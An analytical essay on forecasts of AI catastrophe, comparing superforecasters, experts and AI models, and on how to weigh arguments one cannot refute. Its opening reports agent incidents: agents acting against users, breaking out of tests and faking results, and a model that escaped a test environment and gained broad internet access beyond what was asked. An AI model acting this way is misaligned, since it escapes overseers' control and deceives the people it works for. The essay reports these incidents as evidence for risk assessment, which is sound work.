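The breach wasn't an isolated case. METR has recorded 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* describes one from Anthropic earlier in 2026. A researcher urged an early version of its Mythos model to escape a closed test environment and send a message. The model did so, then went further than asked by gaining broad internet access.

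A count of incidents is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. But the incidents do make it harder to argue, as some skeptics did in 2023, that the case for unwanted power-seeking is purely theoretical.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Despite the incidents it had listed, METR thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

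Both groups can find support in that review. Skeptics can point out that the best-known independent evaluator still thought a catastrophe unlikely. But the concerned group said in 2023 that they would be reassured if years passed without anyone finding dangerous abilities, and this makes sense only if evaluators would notice such abilities. If an evaluator has a 90% chance of detecting them, finding nothing cuts the odds that they exist by a factor of ten, but if the chance is 30%, it cuts the odds by less than a third. A risk that is low because models are weak also won't stay low as they improve.

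### Who has updated

Cotra has said publicly that she was wrong about five things before the investigation, including the number of agents and what they were trying to do, and that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. She writes that, compared with the cheating models were known for six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is a judgment of distance, not a probability, so it can't be turned into bits of evidence. She had also worked on AI risk for years, so her reaction doesn't show how a skeptic would react to the same facts. One reader of her post said the incident hadn't surprised them, and another asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection.

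The superforecasters' median of 2.4% dates from before the breach, so it can't show how they reacted to it. Their 2023 answers suggest how far a consistent skeptic should have moved. The median skeptic would be at about 0.2% if they accept that OpenAI disabled a power-seeking AI, and at about 1% if they also think the breach is as good as an evaluator's finding. We can't just multiply these two updates, because they rest on the same event and nobody asked participants about combinations. A skeptic who is still at 0.1% may have a good reason, such as having pictured something much worse when they answered. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw this problem, noting that people who think AI is safe tend to imagine that any "yes" outcome will be a technicality, while people who think it is dangerous imagine an AI defying a government.

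## Have low forecasts risen as AI has advanced?

Superforecasters expect more of AI than they used to, but their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have hardly changed. In the 2022 tournament, their median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%. In spring 2026, a different panel of superforecasters gave 2.4%. In the years between, AI repeatedly did better than both superforecasters and experts had predicted.

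### How the 2022 forecasts of AI progress turned out

Four of the tournament questions with answers by mid-2025 were about AI's performance on tests. Three covered the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

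| Actual result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts had thought each result two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, they would together favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65, or six bits of evidence. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so together they probably provide only one or two bits.

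The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected technology in general to move fast. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts were not more accurate overall, despite their better record on AI.

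FRI divided the tournament's participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and found no significant correlation between accuracy and their estimates of any long-run risk. The tournament therefore gives little reason to believe the low risk estimates because good forecasters hold them, or the high ones because experts were less wrong about AI. It does give a reason to adjust superforecasters' predictions of AI progress upward.

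This was not a very demanding test of skill. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

A question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists might separate the groups better. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would provide about three bits of evidence in the experts' favor, but a no would provide only about a tenth of a bit in the superforecasters' favor, because both groups thought a no was very likely.

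### Newer forecasts were too slow as well

In June 2025, FRI began a larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Each month it surveys 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Part of their pay depends on their accuracy. FRI plans to run the panel for at least three years and repeat some questions to see whether the same people change their minds.

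In the panel's first surveys, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed about AI progress, though superforecasters expected slightly less, and both groups underestimated it. The median expert thought AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who sits on the panel, had been more optimistic about AI than most of its members, but he forecast only 32% for the end of 2026.

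Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated commercial growth as well as test scores. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning at an annual rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

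The largest misses were in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven problems that a mathematics institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them in September, and in November mathematicians using AI proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054.

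Many of the items in Todd's comparison are ones Todd had made predictions about, and most concern AI's abilities or companies' revenue, so they aren't a random sample of forecasts. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

That last result can't show which side is right about later decades, because both sides expected it. Many superforecasters think society will absorb even very capable AI gradually, and the result fits that view. But people who are more worried didn't expect large economic effects this early either. In March 2025, Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he still expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

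### Superforecasters expect more of AI

The clearest evidence of changed minds comes from two surveys, one in summer 2025 and one in April and May 2026, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel how important AI would be by 2040. Panelists answered on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both surveys.

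| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and closed roughly half the gap between them. In 2025 they most often picked the level that includes credit cards as the most likely, and by 2026 they most often picked the one that includes electricity. Across both groups, 15% of participants moved up more than one level, while 11% moved down more than one.

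Superforecasters also seem to expect AGI earlier than they did in the 2022 tournament, when their median date was 2060. The panel's superforecasters gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2047, three years before the experts' median. The 2060 and 2047 dates are only loosely comparable, because the tournament relied on Bostrom to decide whether AGI exists, the panel relies on a majority of its members, and the 2047 date assumes that AGI arrives this century.

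Forecasters can expect AI to have more impact without expecting it to do more harm. Electricity, for example, ranks high on Silver's scale, and few people regret it. The superforecasters had raised their expectations of impact more than any other group, yet about 70% of them thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public.

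Surveys of AI researchers had already shown the same combination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for machines that can do everything people can moved from 2061 in an early edition of Grace's survey to 2047 in the 2023 edition. Between those editions, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome stayed at 5%. The paper leaves open whether the earlier date reflects real learning or an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away. The habit can't fully explain the change, since 2061 was about 45 years away when researchers gave it.

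### Estimates of catastrophe from 2022 to 2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely an AI catastrophe was, using the tournament's threshold. The experts' median forecasts were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A Bloomberg article that insider.gr published in Greek also gives the superforecasters' medians. The last row of the table shows four AI models' estimates, collected that September.

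| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The superforecasters' figure for 2100 is about 0.2 bits higher, which is too little to mean much when the forecasters were not all the same people. Their figure for 2030 is ten times as high. Someone who thinks the danger is the same every year should lower a "by 2030" estimate as 2030 gets closer, so this rise is more surprising than it looks. Superforecasters may now expect dangerous systems sooner without thinking them much more dangerous. Or the rise may be mostly noise, since few people have a firm sense of the difference between one chance in ten thousand and one in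 a thousand.

The fall in the experts' median for 2100, from 12% to 5%, probably doesn't show a large change toward skepticism, because the two figures come from different groups. The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, and many of its experts had links to effective altruism. The panel's experts are a much larger group that includes economists and policy researchers. If FRI had asked the tournament's AI experts the 2026 question, they might well have given a higher figure than in 2022.

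The new experts also make the disagreement look smaller. The gap in the odds of a catastrophe by 2100 was 2.7 bits between the tournament's two groups and is 1.1 bits between the panel's two groups. The 2026 experts may never have held the tournament experts' higher estimate, so the smaller gap does not show that experts and superforecasters persuaded each other.

### Why other estimates can't fill in the years between

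A trend line drawn through more studies would be unreliable, because small differences in wording can produce very large differences in the answers. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with FRI, of eight experts and ten superforecasters. The full write-up gives the superforecasters' median p(doom) by 2100 as 0.15%, apparently for extinction. In sequence, the tournament's 0.38%, this 0.15% and the panel's 2.4% would suggest a fall followed by a sixteenfold rise. But the 2.4% is for a catastrophe that most of humanity could survive, and the 0.15% comes from ten people whom FRI had asked for an intuitive impression instead of a detailed forecast.

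Forecasts can be much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, such as cyberattacks and AI systems pursuing unintended goals. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses counted as catastrophic. The panel's experts gave only 0.3% for 2030, but their question required more than 800 million deaths.

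Survey results also depend on who responds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined forecasts from a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do all human work would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes like extinction, and half expected such machines by 2030. A survey that recruited more people like them would produce a higher p(doom) even if nobody's opinion had changed.

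Asking the same people the same question again avoids both problems. FRI has done this for AI's importance in 2040, but it hasn't reported any earlier answers from its panel to the question about AI catastrophe, so the 2026 medians are a baseline for measuring change.

### How much faster progress adds to the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked panelists how likely they would think an AI catastrophe was if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimate for each scenario.

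| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts think a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. But in 2025 the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world of 2030 would look most like the rapid scenario, so their overall estimate already included some of the higher risk. An expert who became sure of rapid progress would therefore only go from 5% to 10%, a change of about one bit. Superforecasters' estimates also roughly doubled under rapid progress, which would take them from 2.4% to about 5%.

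This largely explains why four years of surprises from AI barely changed forecasters' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Better test scores are evidence that rapid progress is coming, but even proof of rapid progress would only double the typical panelist's estimate. An argument that raised it further would have to change the panelist's view of what happens after rapid progress.

METR's pilot survey shows this split more sharply. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would become about three times as fast before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When told to suppose that tests had shown AI doing better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended research projects, the experts said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%, so this one piece of evidence would have removed most of the disagreement.

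The same participants also estimated the probabilities of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of Covid-19 and the world's energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%, a gap of more than five bits. When asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar factors, so the gap remained. Experts generally took this acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the world. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and thought that physical limits and human intervention would prevent most of the consequences.

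METR calls these results only suggestive, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The experts were mostly people who forecast AI progress, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. Even so, the results are consistent with the adversarial collaboration, where both groups expected powerful AI but disagreed about what it would do.

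Superforecasters still think AI will probably cause serious harm. The median superforecaster on the 2026 panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62%, and the public's was 35%. Dividing medians is crude, but superforecasters seem to think an AI catastrophe by 2050 is about 1% as likely as such an event, and experts about 3%. In their written reasons, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one could happen.

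An event of this size would make that disagreement easier to settle, because the strength of governments' responses would test the superforecasters' expectation that people will step in. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event will come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it will come by 2035, assuming one happens at all.

### What AI models forecast

On September 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks leading AI models for their own estimates every week. According to FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO takes the median answer of the four models that score highest on a broad index of ability, with no more than one from each model family. The first four were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation.

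The four models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, three times the panel experts' median and about seven times the superforecasters'. Their individual estimates ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The middle two averaged 6% and neither exceeded 7.5%, so both must have been at least 4.5%, and only Opus 5 gave a low figure.

The models' forecasts may differ from the human panel's because the models answered after the Hugging Face breach and the panelists answered before it. The models may also handle small probabilities differently, or may have absorbed more of the worried writing about AI online. FRI could test how much the news mattered by asking the same models again with access only to sources from before June 2026.

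AIRO's estimates also change. Soon after the launch, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported a figure of less than 5% for 2050. A fall from 6% to just under 5% is about a third of a bit, and one model revising its answer could cause it. FRI also replaces models as stronger ones appear, so AIRO may have different members from one season to the next, as the surveys of people do.

AI models have earned some credibility as forecasters. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on FRI's forecasting test. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a competition that summer, but by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. However, both tests used ordinary questions that could be answered soon. Like superforecasters, models have a short record and, as Alexander points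 out, have underestimated AI progress.

Conditional questions may be harder for AI models. On the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than AIRO's models had forecast, their estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, or about half a bit. Alexander says that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year earlier. FRI's staff thought models had improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

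*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects to all such numbers because none comes from a validated model or method. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, advises FRI's panel and considers the panel extremely valuable, so the objection is specifically to probabilities of existential risk. It applies most strongly to the forecasts for 2100, and least to those for accidents and financial losses in the next few years, which FRI can check. Harford hopes we can learn something about larger losses from the smaller ones AIRO tracks. The smaller losses can show whether forecasters underestimate harm from AI the way they underestimated its abilities, though a forecaster could be right about every accident and still be wrong about whether one would grow into a catastrophe.

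## Is it reasonable to stay unmoved by an argument one cannot refute?

It can be reasonable to respond only slightly to an argument one cannot refute. Few people could refute a well-prepared advocate of a fringe medical theory on the spot, and they are right to keep taking their medicine. For the same reason, a forecaster who can't find the false premise in the case for AI doom can justify moving their estimate only a little, but this reason alone doesn't justify an estimate as low as 0.1%.

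### Arguments that convince whether or not they are true

Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander came to think that lacking this skill is often sensible. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously right. Then the critics seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to the critics. This stopped only when he noticed that other cranks were nearly as convincing and contradicted each other. Since he couldn't tell true arguments from false ones in ancient history, a convincing argument there gave him no reason to change his mind.

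How far a convincing argument should move someone therefore depends partly on the reader. Someone who is convinced by 90% of the arguments for true claims and 90% of those for false ones learns nothing from being convinced. Even if only 60% of the arguments for false claims convinced them, a skeptic's probability would rise only from 0.12% to 0.18%. Readers could estimate their own rates by reading both sides of old scientific disputes without knowing who won. Nobody can run that test on claims about AI in 2080, and arguments about distant, abstract matters are probably the easiest to misjudge, because everyday experience doesn't correct the mistakes.

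Alexander was glad that some people never learn to discount every argument. They fall for more cranks, but they are also the people who notice when something everyone takes for granted is wrong. Everyone else can usually wait until the experts agree or the danger becomes obvious. But it would be too late to act after an extinction, and the experts don't agree. Hanania describes a chart in which their estimates of the risk run from 0.1% to 100%, spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale.

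A person who adopts this policy also has to apply it to reassuring arguments. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration expected difficulty with physical skills to hold AI back and governments to step in. Those expectations also come from arguments about the future, so a skeptic who sets such arguments aside has only base rates left.

### What failed prophecies are worth

Predictions of catastrophe have a poor record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming as dangers that many people expected to end civilization. Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) singles out Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth*, which supported similar fears with a computer model. Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks that charts and simulations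 made these forecasts seem more objective than they were, and that the same is true of forecasts of AI doom.

Some of this record is less informative than it looks. Nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so all such predictions on record have failed, whatever the true risk was. Predictions of famine are a fairer test, because survivors could have recorded the correct ones. Also, many warnings were only that a disaster might happen. If someone in 1960 gave nuclear war a 10% chance, the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show that they were wrong.

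Even taken at face value, a run of failed doom predictions doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Suppose someone starts with no idea how often such predictions come true and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next prediction a 1/(n + 2) chance of coming true. Ten failures give 8%, and it takes about 830 to reach 0.12%. The starting assumption is generous to doom predictions, but a skeptic who wants a much lower probability needs another reason for it. Palladium itself accepts that each prediction's reasoning needs its own evaluation.

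The choice of comparison matters even more. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander supposes that there have been a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. He then counts about a dozen times that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. LessWrong users call trading comparisons like this "reference class tennis". The species count is doubtful, since some of those predecessors may have evolved into their successors rather than died out. But it can raise a forecaster's estimate even if they only partly accept it. Giving 95% of the weight to inventions, at a risk of 0.1%, and 5% to species, at a risk of 50%, produces an estimate of 2.6%.

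Practice on short-term questions may teach forecasters to rely too much on things staying the same. If a major change has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 98% of the time on one-year questions. But over 75 years, the change has a 78% chance of happening. Superforecasters know how to do this calculation, but their underestimates of AI progress suggest that the habit of predicting no change may still affect them.

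In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more intelligent than they already were. One failure discussed in 2022 was that models couldn't add one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could. This is an opponent's summary, and it concerns what AI can do, not whether AI is dangerous. Still, it is a good warning against treating "this trend will soon stop" as the cautious assumption.

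### When good forecasters aren't persuaded

A superforecaster who took part in the 2022 tournament drew a harsher lesson from the adversarial collaboration. If a long argument fails to persuade careful people with good records and no particular reason to be biased, he wrote, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the general presumption against long arguments about the future. He thought AI safety researchers had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. He did not claim that the superforecasters' own estimate was correct.

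FRI had picked these skeptics for their low estimates, but the superforecaster pointed out that the 2022 participants, whom FRI hadn't picked that way, hadn't raised their estimates either. One of the skeptics added that their group could still have found flaws in its early thinking and raised its estimates by a few points.

If good forecasters stay unmoved by the argument for doom, how much that should matter to a worried researcher depends on how often a sound argument would also fail to move them. Suppose the researcher thinks the argument is 50% likely to be sound, and puts the risk of doom at 38% if it is and 2% if it isn't, which makes the overall risk 20%. Suppose also that the forecasters would stay unmoved by a sound argument 40% of the time and by an unsound one 80% of the time. If they stay unmoved, the odds that the argument is sound fall by half, and the researcher's estimate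 of the overall risk falls to 14%. But forecasters who have already rejected similar arguments are likely to stay unmoved whether or not this one is sound. If they would stay unmoved by a sound argument 80% of the time and by an unsound one 95% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

So the failure to persuade justifies a modest reduction in the estimates of people who rely on the argument. It would justify a smaller one if the advocates argued poorly, as Peter McCluskey thought many did in the 2022 tournament. It gives the unpersuaded forecasters no reason to lower their own estimates, because those already reflect their low opinion of the argument.

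### Does any probability of extinction have a basis?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against such probabilities in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026. They consider the ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a skeptic.

One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and different choices of data might change the answer by 20%. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are harder to predict, but they resemble other broken agreements. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent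 AI or lose control of it.

Another is deduction from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects AI progress to human extinction.

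That leaves subjective judgment, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show skill at very small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would be ahead on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. A tournament of only rare events would distinguish them much sooner, but success in it might not carry over to AI.

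This critique is convincing about precision, but it doesn't show that the risk is low, and Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes write as if it did. They list reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as worried people being more likely to take up forecasting, but not reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They defend this by saying that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates. That may be a good rule for governments, but a person could accept it and still privately believe the risk is 20%.

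Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay asks why, given the uncertainty, the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A person can judge the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but that judgment relies on the same kind of speculation they distrust in others.

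Alexander had made a similar objection to the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody can foresee the effects of a technology as radical as AI and that people should therefore go ahead. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Not knowing what it was going to do wouldn't reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want wouldn't make each of them 1% likely. Alexander then says that total uncertainty calls for 50%, but the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as in the dispute over burden of proof.

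Cowen has a better point, which Alexander doesn't answer. It is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a complicated world will hold together, so people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is a reason to discount a vivid story of doom, but it doesn't establish what the initial estimate should have been.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can show that a forecast of 0.12% is accurate, or that raising it to 20% makes it more accurate. Their critique therefore doesn't justify moving the forecast up or down. It also makes the apparent stability of low forecasts less convincing, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect forecasters who are paid to predict each other's answers to anchor on published medians.

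Forecasters can still use a number to record how confident they are. The essay *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, accepts percentages for existential threats as long as everyone understands that they aren't like lottery odds. When people have to act, it is hard to avoid making a judgment of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a doctor who can't tell whether surgery or medication is better. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but the patient goes without surgery while she does.

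Even an accurate forecast might not help much in deciding what to do. Harford retells a story about a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think about what form it would take. Their forecast might have been perfect without anyone foreseeing laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two governments could agree on a 5% risk and prepare for entirely different disasters. Persuading someone that a particular failure is possible, and of what would prevent it, may be more useful than raising their estimate of the total risk.

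### When two informed people differ

Philosophers usually discuss disagreement between "epistemic peers", people who are equally likely to judge a question correctly. In the standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Most people agree that both should become much less confident. On the equal weight view, each should treat the other's answer as just as likely to be right as their own. Elga (2006) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that rejecting this view leads to absurdity, because a person could then conclude that they were the better judge just by noting each disagreement and assuming that the other had made most of the mistakes.

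Benjamin Sherman quotes Elga's rule for how much to change your confidence after a disagreement. Your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking about the question, to being right if the two of you disagreed. Under this rule, friends who have each been right in half of their past disputes should each be 50% confident.

The rule of splitting the difference is harder to apply to p(doom), even for people who accept each other as peers. If one person says 70% and the other 30%, any sensible way of doing it gives 50%. But with the skeptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%, an ordinary average gives 10%, while averaging the log odds gives 1.7%. The ordinary average suits someone who thinks one group is right but can't tell which, and the lower figure suits someone who thinks one group's odds are too low and the other's too high by about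 the same factor.

Other philosophers defend standing firm. Peter van Inwagen thinks a person may have an insight they can't communicate, though their opponent may have one too. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that a peer's belief is evidence of how good the shared evidence is, not further evidence for the conclusion. On this view, a skeptic who has already weighed the case for doom would count it twice by also deferring to the people it convinced. This is a fair warning, but it works best when a person can be sure they weighed the evidence correctly, and nobody can recheck an argument about AI the way they can recheck a bill.

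The two groups may not be peers. Elga doubts that people in messy real disputes often are. McGlynn (2007) explains this doubt with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann admires Beth's intelligence and education but thinks Beth is wrong about many related questions, so Ann never regarded her as equally reliable on abortion. The skeptics and the concerned group likewise disagree about how far to trust theory and how fast the world changes. If they set aside everything in dispute, they have little left with which to judge each other's reliability.

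There is some evidence that the less worried forecasters are more reliable. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy looks for evidence of reliability that doesn't depend on who is right about extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least worried third gave 0.01%. Clancy suspects that pessimists are drawn to the study of catastrophe, and sees no similar reason for optimists to do well in forecasting tournaments. He also checked older expert forecasts of biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The experts' middle estimates implied 2.75 attacks and their lowest implied 1.23, but there was apparently only one.

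Clancy concludes that the superforecasters are about 75% likely to be right and the experts 25%. He was thinking mainly of engineered diseases, and one attack is very little evidence. The experts' better record on AI progress also favors the experts. But applying his odds to the tournament's figures for AI extinction by 2100 gives about 1% (three quarters of the superforecasters' 0.38% plus one quarter of the experts' 3%). Even someone who trusts the superforecasters three times as much as the experts should therefore end up well above the superforecasters' median.

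The same arithmetic makes an estimate of 0.12% hard to defend. If there is a 1% chance that the concerned group has the right picture, and the risk on that picture is 20%, that possibility alone adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate. A skeptic at 0.12% must therefore be more than 99% sure that the group is wrong. This can't be a general rule for raising estimates, because anybody can announce a high number. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which deserves no attention without evidence. The concerned group has earned more attention than that, because its members know the subject and several have good records on ordinary forecasts.

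On that basis, it seems reasonable for a skeptic to give the concerned participants a 5–10% chance of being right, which would put the skeptic's own forecast at roughly 1–2%. If the concerned participants gave the skeptics' picture a 75% chance of being right, their forecast would fall from 20% to about 5%. Neither group would have to find a mistake in the other's argument first.

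## What would a decisive argument look like?

Raising a skeptic's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe much above 1–2% would take an argument that the skeptic accepts. No argument for danger or for safety has clearly been decisive. Philosophers have tried to define what makes any argument successful, and physicists have largely settled whether certain experiments could destroy the world.

### What philosophers count as success

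The philosopher Peter van Inwagen proposes a test in his 2006 book *The Problem of Evil*. Two debaters argue before neutral listeners, and all of them are highly intelligent, honest and endlessly patient. An argument succeeds if it can win the listeners over while an equally able opponent answers it. Van Inwagen rejected stricter standards as too hard to meet, as Fischer and Tognazzini explain in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure* (2007). One of those standards required an argument to convert a committed opponent, which is close to what the Forecasting Research Institute asked of both sides in its debates.

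Van Inwagen concludes that every argument for a substantial philosophical claim fails even his gentler test. As evidence, he notes that philosophers still disagree about the best-known arguments after years of debate. A reviewer of *The Problem of Evil* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that real debates are a good guide to ideal ones. The reviewer adds that an argument could make neutral listeners think its conclusion much more likely and still count as a failure because they didn't fully accept it. The philosopher David Alexander objects that, on van Inwagen's account, anyone neutral about a philosophical claim should stay neutral forever.

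Fischer and Tognazzini suggest grading arguments by how far they move a neutral listener. This suits p(doom) better, but how far an argument moves a listener also depends on where the listener starts. Fischer and Tognazzini notice a similar problem and suggest that the starting point should match the claim's objective probability, but people disagree about what that probability is for AI doom.

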